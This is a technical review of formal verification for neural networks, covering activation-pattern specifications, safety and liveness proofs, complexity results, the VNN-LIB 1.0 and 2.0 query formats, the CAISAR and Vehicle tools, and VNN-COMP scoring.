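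A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Defining the correct region around an example therefore requires a rule for labelling images, and people train networks because they can't write that rule down.

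### Patterns inside the network

Small balls around training images avoid images that the network mislabels, but they leave out most real ones. Geng and colleagues show this with an MNIST test image of a 1. The nearest training image is 0.5294 away, but the network labels a counterexample only 0.2 from that training image as an 8. Any ball around the training image that reaches the test image therefore also contains the counterexample. The largest ε in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and even the closest two images with the same label in the whole dataset are much further apart than that. Balls of that size around the training images covered none of the test images.

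Their alternative is to describe a class of inputs by the network's response to them. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, with a positive output, or off. Images of the same digit tend to turn many of the same units on and off, even when their pixels differ a lot. Geng and colleagues extract an activation pattern for each label by running the training images with that label through the network and counting how often each unit is on. Given a threshold δ, the pattern requires a unit to be

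- on, if at least a fraction δ of the images turn it on;
- off, if at most a fraction 1 − δ of the images turn it on;
- in either state otherwise.

A small example has six units and 20 training points, ten for each of two labels. Eight of the ten points with the first label gave the states (on, off, off, on, off, on). The other two differed only in that the second unit was on. The pattern for the first label therefore leaves the second unit free and fixes the other five.

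The property to verify is then

for all x: x follows the pattern for label c ⇒ f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j

This property has a precondition and a postcondition, as usual, but the precondition refers to units inside the network. An existing verifier, Marabou, can check it with almost no modification. For a unit that must be on, the user replaces ReLU(z) with z and adds the condition z ≥ 0. For a unit that must be off, the user sets the output to 0. The verifier no longer has to split these fixed units into cases, which makes the proof easier.

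Lowering δ makes a pattern stricter, which makes it more useful for proofs, but fewer inputs follow it. With δ = 1, 99% of the test images of the digit 1 follow its pattern, but the pattern is too loose to prove much, and some inputs follow the patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every input following the pattern for 1, anywhere in the input space, receives the label 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. With δ = 0.9, coverage falls to 11%. The paper's abstract gives the 84% figure as the result for MNIST, but it is the highest of the ten digits at δ = 0.99. The lowest is 71%, for the digit 8.

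The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven images for which the ordinary ball contains a counterexample and restricted each ball to inputs that also follow the pattern. With δ = 0.9 and a ball ten times the usual radius, they obtained proofs for three of the seven, each ruling out only one wrong label.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, improved coverage by removing unnecessary requirements from the patterns. Their most thorough method goes through the units one at a time, drops the requirement on a unit, and asks Marabou whether the property still holds. If it does, the unit stays free. If it doesn't, or if Marabou takes more than five minutes, the requirement returns. For three MNIST digits, this gave:

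| Digit | Units fixed before | Units fixed after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 72% | 99% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75% | 97% |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is lower here than the 84% in the 2023 paper, so the gain is best measured from this experiment's own starting point. The method calls the verifier more than 700 times for each digit. A randomised version needs only about 30 calls and still covers 93% to 94% of the test images.

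Geng and colleagues also applied patterns to ACAS Xu, in the region of a head-on encounter where "weak left" is the right advice. Balls around three reference points covered about 4% of this region, a pattern from the same three points covered about 11%, and a reduced pattern from the whole region covered about 32%. Even with the reduced pattern, about two-thirds of the region has no guarantee.

Geng and colleagues could not verify the patterns on VGG-19, a large image classifier. They could only estimate patterns for its last layers, which contain 8,192 units. These patterns rejected every deliberately altered image in their tests, which makes them promising as a warning system but is not a proof.

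A more basic objection is that a property taken from a network can include the network's mistakes. The proof shows that all inputs with a certain internal pattern receive the same label, but not that the label is correct. If a network has learned to treat many bright pixels as a sign of an 8, the units that respond to bright pixels can become part of the pattern for 8, and the proof then also covers images wrongly labelled as 8.

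Such errors seem to be rare on ordinary test images. The counts that Geng and colleagues report for δ = 0.99 add up to 7,815 of the 10,000 MNIST test images following the pattern for their own digit, and only 24 cases of an image following the pattern for a different digit. They suggest that some of the disagreements come from flaws in the data, and show a test image labelled 7 that looks much like a 1.

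This evidence has the same weakness as the test accuracy of the certified network that Tramèr and colleagues examined, which also did well on standard test images but failed on digits that people had altered. Reducing the patterns probably makes this more of a concern. Geng and colleagues (2024) estimate that reduction makes the region a pattern covers a million to a billion times larger, while the number of test images in the region rises by less than half. Almost all of the added region therefore consists of inputs that nobody has labelled, and the only check on them is that the network treats them consistently.

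Activation patterns also cannot serve as requirements set in advance, because each pattern refers to particular units of one trained network. Retraining the network means extracting a new pattern and proving a new property. By contrast, an engineer can write property 3 of ACAS Xu before any network exists and apply it to every candidate network.

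## Why safety and invariance are the cheapest properties to prove

An engineer may be unable to prove even a precise requirement. An existing verifier can check some kinds of property with one query. Others need someone to invent a mathematical argument first, and for some questions no general method can exist. These differences come from logic, so perfect specifications would not remove them.

Verification tools for ordinary software also concentrate on simple safety properties, although programmers usually know what their programs should do. *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability* (Beyer, Jankola and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 30 tools in the annual software verification competition check reachability, meaning whether a run can get to a state that breaks a stated condition. Far fewer check whether a program always terminates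 or whether its arithmetic overflows. Termination is a liveness property, but the absence of overflow is a safety property, so liveness alone can't explain the gap. The paper attributes the gap to the time developers need to add each new kind of property to a tool.

### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, suppose a room's heating must stay on until the room reaches 19 degrees. The safety part is that the heating never goes off before then, and the liveness part is that the room eventually reaches 19 degrees.

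The general proof is short. Let P be the set of infinite runs that satisfy the property.

- Let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to some run in P. This is a safety property, because a run outside S has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. This is a liveness property. If a finite beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

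A run belongs to P exactly when it belongs to both S and L. The theorem does not cover hyperproperties such as monotonicity, because no single run satisfies or violates them.

The safety part is easier to check because every violation shows up within a finite number of steps. To look for one within k steps, a verifier can chain k copies of the network and of the system's dynamics into one larger function and run the standard verification query on it. The computation required grows with k. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, checked how far a simulated lunar lander can tilt under a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. Their method determined whether the tilt stays below 6 degrees in less than a tenth of a second for the first step, 33 seconds for the fourth and 396 seconds for the tenth. An older tool exceeded the limit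 of 10,000 seconds at the sixth step.

A violation of a liveness property is an infinite run, which a verifier can report only if the run has a regular form. This is usually a *lasso*, a finite path that leads into a loop. In a system with finitely many states, every infinite run must revisit a state, so if some run never reaches the goal, there is a lasso that never reaches it either. The verifier can then search for that lasso as a finite witness. This is why, as Beyer and colleagues point out, liveness can be reduced to safety for any finite system. A system whose state is a real number may never revisit a state, so this argument does not apply to it in general.

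### A system that halves its state

A very small closed loop shows what each kind of proof requires. Let the state x be a single number that starts between −1 and 1, and let the controller be a network with two ReLU units:

f(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x)

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t))

The controller computes −0.5x, so each step halves the state.

**Always.** The first requirement is that x always stays between −1 and 1. It takes one query:

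for all x: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ −1 ≤ x + f(x) ≤ 1

Interval arithmetic gives a false alarm if it bounds x and f(x) separately, because [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] add up to [−1.5, 1.5]. But x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the next state, x + f(x), simplifies to 0.5 · ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(−x). Interval arithmetic then gives [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside [−1, 1] and so proves the property. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore an invariant, and by induction the state stays in it at every later step.

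This proof is easy because the allowed region is an invariant, which is often not the case. A car that is one metre from a wall and moving fast is still in the allowed region, but it will hit the wall. To prove that a car never hits the wall, someone has to find a smaller region, such as the states that leave enough distance to brake, and show that the car never leaves it.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically in two ways. One search starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds the states that follow, until a step adds nothing new. For the halving system it stops after one step, since every next state is already in [−1, 1]. The other search starts from all conceivable states and computes which can still occur after one step, two steps and so on, until only allowed states remain. Either search can run forever without finding an invariant, so they cap the number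 of steps and return "unknown" if a search reaches the cap.

**Eventually.** The second requirement is that x eventually comes within 0.1 of zero. Knowing that x stays in [−1, 1] doesn't help, because a run could stay there without ever reaching the target. The usual proof needs a *ranking function*, a function of the state that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target and cannot keep falling forever. Here |x| works. Outside the target, |x| is more than 0.1, so halving it removes more than 0.05. The query is

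for all x: 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 ⇒ |x| − |x + f(x)| ≥ 0.05

A verifier for ReLU networks can handle this query, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the precondition consists of two intervals. The ranking function starts at 1 or less. If the first 18 states were all outside the target, the next one would satisfy |x| ≤ 1 − 18 × 0.05 = 0.1, which puts it inside the target. The system therefore reaches the target within 18 steps. The argument also relies on the invariant, because the query covers only states with |x| ≤ 1.

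The true worst case is 4 steps, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625. The bound of 18 is loose because it assumes the smallest possible decrease at every step, but the decrease from 1 to 0.5 is ten times as large.

A better ranking function gives the exact answer. Let V take the values −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at |x| = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, with straight lines in between. Halving x lowers V by exactly 1. Since V is 3.25 at |x| = 1, four steps always bring it below zero, which puts x in the target.

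Such a function can be hard to find, though. This one was easy to design only because the controller obviously halves its state, and nobody has a comparable description of a trained controller with thousands of units. Finding certificates for real controllers is a research field of its own.

A verifier can sometimes prove that a system eventually reaches its target by guessing a deadline. For the halving system, it can chain four copies and prove directly that one of the resulting states is in the target. With three copies, it would find the counterexample x = 1. But some systems always reach their target even though no single deadline works for every starting point. For example, if a system doubles its state at each step and can start at any positive number up to 1, every run eventually exceeds 1, but a run that starts close enough to zero will miss any proposed deadline.

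Refuting an "eventually" requirement can also be difficult. Suppose a system starts at x = 1 and halves x at every step, and the requirement is that x eventually equals exactly 0. The run violates the requirement, but its states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never repeat, so there is no lasso to show the violation. An invariant proves it instead, because halving a positive number gives a positive number, which keeps the run in the region 0 < x ≤ 1. Hosseini and colleagues use both lassos and invariants to refute such requirements.

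**Always eventually.** The third requirement is that x keeps returning to within 0.1 of zero forever. In the halving system this follows from the previous proof, because a state that has reached the target never leaves it. Now suppose that whenever x is in the target, a disturbance can move it to any point between −1 and 1. The proof must then cover the states after every disturbance, whereas a proof of "eventually" only has to cover the states up to the first visit. The states after each disturbance must lie in the invariant, and the ranking function must decrease from each of them until x next reaches the target. In this example |x| still works as the ranking function, and x returns to the target within 18 steps of each disturbance.

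Requirements with several goals need still more complex proofs. Proving that a patrol robot keeps visiting two places in turn requires a ranking function for each place and a record of which one comes next. Software verifiers often keep such records in a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that accepts an infinite run if the run visits a marked state infinitely often. The verifier then analyses the automaton together with the system, so the problem is already larger when the search for ranking functions begins.

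### How hard the questions are in the worst case

Complexity theory gives another way to compare properties. It classifies a problem by how the cost of the hardest instances grows with their size.

| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a network without ReLU units, which is purely linear, produce an output in a given region from an input in a given region? | Polynomial time |
| The same question for a ReLU network | NP-complete |
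| How many inputs violate the property? | #P-complete |
| Does a statement that alternates "for all" and "there exists" hold for a ReLU network? | Decidable, but the known general methods are very expensive |
| The same question when the network can also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU | Unknown whether any algorithm can decide it |
| Can a recurrent network's output reach a threshold for some input sequence of any length? | Undecidable |

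Verifying a single network means checking whether some input satisfies one set of linear inequalities while the output satisfies another. If the network is linear, Bollig notes, this is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. With ReLU units, the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a "yes" answer is quick to check with the right hint, here a list of which units are on and which are off, because fixing them leaves a linear program. But nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

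Katz and colleagues gave the result in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a polynomial bound missing from an earlier argument and shows that the problem is also hard for networks using only ReLU activations.

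The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" and may contain negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The result is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − x instead of x. The network adds up the results for all k clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach k.

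The inputs must also be 0 or 1, although the network accepts any real number. Bollig presents a small gadget that enforces this:

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

Each gadget outputs 0 only when its input x is 0 or 1. The verifier must decide whether some input to the network makes every gadget output 0 and the clause sum equal k. A verifier that could always do this quickly could also solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

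Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short, but a proof may have to rule out exponentially many combinations of units.

Bollig shows that the same classification covers every property that needs only "for all" quantifiers, including properties with several inputs or several networks. Examples include fairness, injectivity (different inputs give different outputs) and the equivalence of two networks. Comparing two loan applicants is therefore in the same complexity class as checking one image, so complexity class can't explain why such comparisons are rare in benchmarks.

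A single counterexample does not reveal whether violations are common. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari et al., 2023) proves that counting violating inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that count the solutions of NP problems. The 3SAT construction shows why counting is hard. Its gadget allows only zeros and ones, so every solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, and counting these inputs counts the solutions. A correct count also settles whether any violation exists, so counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an approximation that takes a fraction of the time but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

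Some requirements have alternating quantifiers, which combine "for all" with "there exists". An example is the requirement that in every situation, some available action keeps a vehicle safe. Bollig's example is surjectivity, which requires that for every possible output, some input produces it.

A counterexample to surjectivity is an output that no input produces, and running the network cannot confirm that no input produces it. For instance, the earlier network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂ never outputs −1, but confirming this requires a proof covering every input, which is a complete verification problem in itself.

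For ReLU networks, an algorithm can still decide any such statement. Bollig's method encodes real numbers as infinite strings of digits and builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the solutions. Handling a "there exists" and then negating the result can make the automaton exponentially larger, and statements that alternate between "for all" and "there exists" require this repeatedly. The known upper bound on the size of the smallest suitable automaton is doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential), but this does not show that every useful statement of this kind needs an automaton that large.

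For networks that also use sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic variant of ReLU, the question is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open problem about arithmetic with the exponential function, so nobody knows whether an algorithm can answer it.

A recurrent network has a memory that it updates with each new input. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence of any finite length brings its output to at least one half. This is because the memory consists of exact numbers, whose digits can hold unlimited information. A recurrent network can therefore imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will eventually do.

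Hosseini and colleagues prove two related results for controllers in a closed loop, provided that ReLU-like functions describe the whole system. An algorithm can always decide whether the system meets a requirement that covers a fixed number of steps, but the problem is undecidable without a time limit. This is true even for a feed-forward controller, because a closed loop that feeds a network's output back as its next input works like a recurrent network.

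"The output never reaches one half" is a safety property, and whether it holds is undecidable, so safety over unlimited time is not easy to prove in general either. It is easy to prove when there is a deadline or a suitable invariant is known. Undecidability does not rule out proofs about particular systems, as the halving system shows. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a real chip, because a chip has finitely many states, but there are far too many to check one by one.

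### Why researchers can still check local robustness

Worst-case difficulty doesn't determine what researchers verify, since they often verify local robustness, which is also NP-hard. A small change to the 3SAT network shows that it is NP-hard. Let s be the sum of the clause results minus the sum of the inputs' distances to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the puzzle has a solution, s reaches k there. If it has none, s is at most k − 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1 (assuming that each clause contains three different variables).

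We can now build a classifier that gives label A a constant score of k − 0.5 and label B the score s. The reference input has every coordinate at 0.5 and receives label A, and we set ε = 0.5. Some input in the box receives label B exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A smaller ε doesn't make the worst case easier, because the first layer can magnify small differences.

Researchers still check local robustness on a large scale, and a single competition benchmark involved 60,000 queries. Trained networks are not designed to encode logic puzzles, and the difficulty of a query depends largely on how many ReLU units can be either on or off within the input region.

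A small region usually leaves few units undecided. For the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with reference point (0.7, 0.2) and ε = 0.01, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.48 and 0.52, so the first unit is always on and the second is always off. The network is therefore linear in this box, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of outputs without splitting. Over the whole unit square, as in the earlier example, both units are undecided and the same method gives a loose bound.

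The early results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks fit this explanation. Katz and colleagues proved property 3, which covers a tiny part of the input space, on every network they tried. Their verifier timed out on property 7, which seems to cover the whole input range. The contrast is large, but one timeout is weak evidence, especially because the two properties also require different outputs.

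Comparisons between inputs take more computation in practice than local robustness, despite having the same complexity class, partly because a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units. Both inputs may also range over a large region, so many units in each copy can remain undecided. The monotonicity properties in the Collins Aerospace benchmark avoid some of this computation by covering only the neighbourhoods of particular test points.

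## How query languages and shared benchmarks limit what can be asked

Even if a property is precise and takes little compute to check, someone has to write it in a format the verifier can read. The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has used the VNN-LIB format since its second edition. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that VNN-LIB's designers made the first version for local robustness, and that other kinds of properties often don't fit the format. The competition's rules also influence which properties developers spend time supporting.

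### What VNN-LIB 1.0 can express

The earlier two-unit network computes the distance between two inputs. To prove that its output stays below 1.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, a user could write:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs and Y0 is the output. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format. The first four lines are the precondition. The last line is the negation of the postcondition, because queries describe violations. The user has to write this negation by hand.

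In a local robustness query, the last line is a list of comparisons joined by "or", one for each wrong label that could score highest. VNN-LIB has no notation for whole vectors, so the query needs separate bounds for every pixel. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues with 792 inputs and 10 labels, a property that can be written in one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

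Alberti and colleagues summarise what a query can state in one formula:

for all x: a ≤ x ≤ b ⇒ c ≤ f(x) ≤ d, and f_p(x) ≤ f_k(x) for every k in K

Here a, b, c and d are fixed vectors, p is one chosen output and K is a set of other outputs. The competition also allows queries that join several such conditions with "or", but each condition still compares a variable with a number or with another variable.

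VNN-LIB 1.0 in theory uses linear real arithmetic, which includes weighted sums such as 2x + 3y ≤ 1, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express. The confusion arises partly because version 1.0 never had an official grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages.

### Moving the property into the network

Benchmark proposers have worked around these limits by adding part of the property to the network. The linearizenn benchmark is a simple case. Its controller for a taxiing aircraft must stay close to a linear function of the aircraft's state. Suppose that function is 0.5x + 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.05. The requirement is then

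−0.05 ≤ f(x) − 0.5x − 0.1 ≤ 0.05

The property relates an output to an input, which the format doesn't support. The proposers therefore added a skip connection, which carries the input past the other layers, followed by a linear layer. In the example, the linear layer would compute d(x) = f(x) − 0.5x − 0.1, so the query only has to bound d(x). Nine of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition answered all 60 instances correctly, so most verifiers could handle the property once it fitted the format.

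In ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, checking a prediction against the grid's constraints requires quadratic and trigonometric functions. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the proposers built these calculations into a second half of the network, which outputs the size of each violation (Ladner and colleagues reproduce their explanation). This makes the query simple, but the verifier has to handle sines and cosines inside the network. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled 68 of the 69 instances, while PyRAT settled 40 and NNV 19.

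The nn4sys benchmark involved a bigger change. One of its applications is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, in which the first network's output selects the second network that gives the answer. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this switch, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. In linearizenn and ml4acopf, the modified network contains the original, so a proof about one carries over to the other. The larger nn4sys network is a different function from the tree, so a bound on its errors doesn't apply to the tree.

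Properties that involve two networks, or two runs of one network, require another workaround, which is to merge the copies into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then can't reuse its analysis of one copy when it analyses the other. Users also verify a different file from the one they deploy.

Proof methods did not require such a narrow format. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues verified a class of nonlinear properties they call convex-relaxable. Their examples include conservation of energy in a learned model of a physical system and a limit on the error when a system adds handwritten digits.

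A user can replace a nonlinear condition with a simpler one that implies it. Suppose a network has two outputs between 0 and 1, and the requirement is y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1.5. On this range y² is never more than y, so proving the linear condition y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.5 is enough. As with other relaxations, this can cause a false alarm. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.8 violate the linear condition because their sum is 1.6, but they satisfy the original one because their squares add up to 1.28.

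### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes many of these restrictions. A query now begins by declaring one or more networks and naming their inputs and outputs. The following query, with its version line and input bounds left out, compares a network with a retrained copy:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network new
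  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (>= (- W[0] Y[0]) 0.1))
```

The verifier must decide whether the new network's output can exceed the old one's by 0.1 or more on the same input. The "isomorphic-to" line means the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights. For two runs of one network, the user writes "equal-to" instead. Either line lets a verifier share its deductions between the copies.

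A query can also refer to the output of a hidden layer. Users could therefore directly write conditions that fix certain units as on or off, as the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues do.

The word "real" in the example is a type that explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network will round its calculations. With a type such as float32, the user requires an answer about 32-bit arithmetic. The distinction matters because, as Cordeiro and colleagues report, Jia and Rinard have developed a method for finding cases where a property proved for the real-valued network fails in the rounded one.

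Roy and colleagues also give every query a precise mathematical meaning, and they encoded the standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. But a query's meaning still depends on what the network file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation, for instance, defines convolution only as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. VNN-LIB therefore leaves the network's semantics to be supplied separately. A working group has been writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

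Products of variables are new in version 2.0, though the multiplication sign may be the same as in 1.0. The 2026 papers disagree about whether nonlinear arithmetic is new. Ladner and colleagues present it as an addition. Roy and colleagues write that 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, but later list nonlinear arithmetic among the new features. The grammar of 2.0 allows multiplication of any two arithmetic expressions, so a query can contain X[0] times Y[0], or X[0] times itself. It has no division, exponentials or trigonometric functions. Version 1.0 has no grammar, but both Cordeiro and colleagues and Alberti and colleagues place it within linear arithmetic, where at least one factor in every product must be a constant. The ml4acopf proposers could now move their quadratic terms into the query, but the sines and cosines would have to stay in the network.

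The table below compares the two versions.

| Requirement | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on inputs and outputs, comparisons between outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sums of inputs and outputs | By changing the network | Yes |
| Products of variables | By changing the network | Yes |
| Division, exponentials, trigonometric functions | By changing the network | By changing the network |
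| Conditions on hidden units | By changing the network | Yes |
| Two runs or two networks | By merging files | Yes |
| A fixed number of steps in a closed loop | By merging files | Yes, if the dynamics are polynomial |
| Behaviour over unlimited time | Only through a certificate | Only through a certificate |
| "For every ... there exists ..." | No | Only if the choices are few enough to list |
| Probabilities | No | No |

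The heated room from the introduction shows how a query can cover a fixed number of steps. The next temperature is 0.9 times the current one, plus 1, plus the controller's output. A user can declare one copy of the controller for each step and link them with assertions such as

```
(assert (== V[0] (+ (* 0.9 X[0]) 1.0 Y[0])))
```

where X and Y are the first copy's input and output, and V is the second copy's input. The language has no operator for "always" or "eventually", so no finite list of copies covers a run without a time limit.

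The other gaps in the table come from the form of the queries. Every VNN-LIB 2.0 query is a search for an input, or a set of inputs, that satisfies all the assertions. The earlier requirement that a vehicle has a safe action available in every situation is violated if there is a situation in which all actions are unsafe, so the verifier would need to combine "there exists" with "for all". If there are only five possible actions, a user can write a separate assertion that each one is unsafe, but this is impossible for a continuous range of steering angles.

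The query language also cannot express probability requirements, because its grammar has no way to state a distribution over inputs. Suppose a network may give a wrong answer on at most one input in a thousand. A single wrong answer does not violate this requirement, so the verifier would need to add up the probabilities of all the inputs that produce wrong answers.

### Languages closer to the requirement

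VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a format for individual queries. Two research projects, CAISAR and Vehicle, offer languages that let a person write the requirement more naturally and have a compiler generate the queries. Both can load a dataset, so one short definition of robustness covers every image in it.

CAISAR comes from CEA-List, a French research institute that also develops PyRAT. It extends Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and can send the resulting queries to nine verification tools. Its main technique automates what the linearizenn proposers did by hand. Alberti and colleagues give the example

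nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

This requirement involves adding numbers to inputs, using one network twice, and feeding its output into another network. CAISAR builds a new network, nn₃, that performs the whole calculation, and uses an existing verifier to check whether nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0.

The compiler can produce such queries more easily than the verifiers can answer them. Alberti and colleagues tested two properties, each involving a pair of networks. In the first, one network takes the other's output as its input. Two of the three tools timed out after an hour, and the third reported that the property did not hold. Every tool timed out on the second property, which required the two networks' outputs to differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a better query language will not be enough to verify some properties.

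Vehicle is a functional programming language whose types include the sizes of vectors and images, so its compiler can catch size mismatches before verification starts. Vehicle can turn one specification into queries for a verifier, a loss function that trains the network towards the property, and a statement in Agda to use in a larger proof. It connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both projects.

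### The embedding gap

The larger proof matters because a network is usually one part of a program. The program deals with things like distances, switches and aircraft, but the network receives only a vector of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

In their notation, e is the function that turns a real-world input into a vector, f is the network, and u turns the network's output back into something meaningful. The combination of all three, h(x) = u(f(e(x))), is called the solution. The rest of the program, s, uses the solution to do its job. To prove a property of the whole program, Cordeiro and colleagues divide the work into three lemmas:

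1. The network f satisfies the *network property*, a statement about vectors.
2. If any network g satisfies the network property, then u(g(e(x))) satisfies the *solution property*, a statement about real-world inputs and outputs.
3. If any solution h satisfies the solution property, then the program that uses h satisfies the *program property*.

A neural network verifier proves only the first lemma. Someone has to prove the other two separately, or assume them.

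For example, engineers wrote property 1 of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in feet and feet per second, with a limit of 1500 on the score for doing nothing. This is a solution property. Before running the networks, a user subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range, and the output scores are on a similar scale. To recover the original score, the user multiplies the output by about 373.95 and adds about 7.52, so the limit in the network property is (1500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.99. A mistake in this conversion would leave the first lemma true but useless. The program property would be that the system keeps two aircraft apart, and proving the third lemma would require a model of how they fly.

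Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to state the ten properties in the original units. The compiler added the conversions to the network, so nobody had to calculate converted values such as 3.99 by hand. This made verification harder for some tools. PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in their usual form but only two with the conversions included, and it ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in their usual form. With the conversions, it gave the same answers for seven, usually in about the same time, but crashed on the other three. A Python version of Marabou, run with the conversions, reported counterexamples to four properties that other verifiers had proved. It made the same mistake on one of the four, property 10, in the usual form. Part of the slowdown occurs because CAISAR handles inputs one number at a time, whereas verifiers work best on whole vectors.

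Some inputs don't take a continuous range of values. Cordeiro and colleagues consider an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 1 and 0. An exact query would require x = 0 or x = 1. Every such "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, and 20 yes/no inputs already have 1,048,576 combinations, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead.

The range includes values such as 0.97, which mean nothing in the application. A proof for the whole range still covers the two real answers, 0 and 1, so the second lemma remains true. But if a network behaves correctly at 0 and 1 and badly at 0.97, the verifier will report a counterexample that could never occur, and the user can't tell from the verdict alone whether the original requirement fails.

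### What the competition rewards

The competition's rules affect which kinds of property developers support, although the organisers don't favour any kind. Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes to the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six, including all four that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

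Ladner and colleagues don't report who voted for what. Teams have a reason to vote for problems that their tools can already solve, but a lack of time may also explain the result, since the new format appeared in the same year and teams had to submit their tools by mid-July. Every benchmark in the regular track also came in a 2.0 version, so the community did not reject the format.

The organisers score both tracks, but the ranking of the 13 tools follows the regular track alone. Only six tools have a score in the extended track:

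| Tool | Place | Regular track (maximum 2,400) | Extended track (maximum 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 478.0 |
| NNV | 5 | 1149.5 | 271.3 |
| CORA | 6 | 1055.5 | 158.0 |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 178.0 |

The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, entered only the regular track. For the other tools, a missing score doesn't prove they couldn't read the queries, because the results also omit tools that timed out on every instance of a benchmark. Still, a team could do well in 2026 without supporting any property that requires the new format.

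On each benchmark, the tool with the best result receives 100 points, and other tools receive points in proportion. The 11 benchmarks that the earlier tally classified as robustness are all in the regular track. A tool that matched the best result on each of them and did nothing else would score 1,100, enough for sixth place.

But equal weighting also favours unusual properties. The cersyve benchmark, which checks certificates for controllers, has only 12 instances, so each is worth about 8.3 points to a leading tool. Each of the 1,080 instances in safenlp, which use boxes around sentences, is worth less than a tenth of a point. If the organisers counted instances instead, developers would have much less reason to work on certificates.

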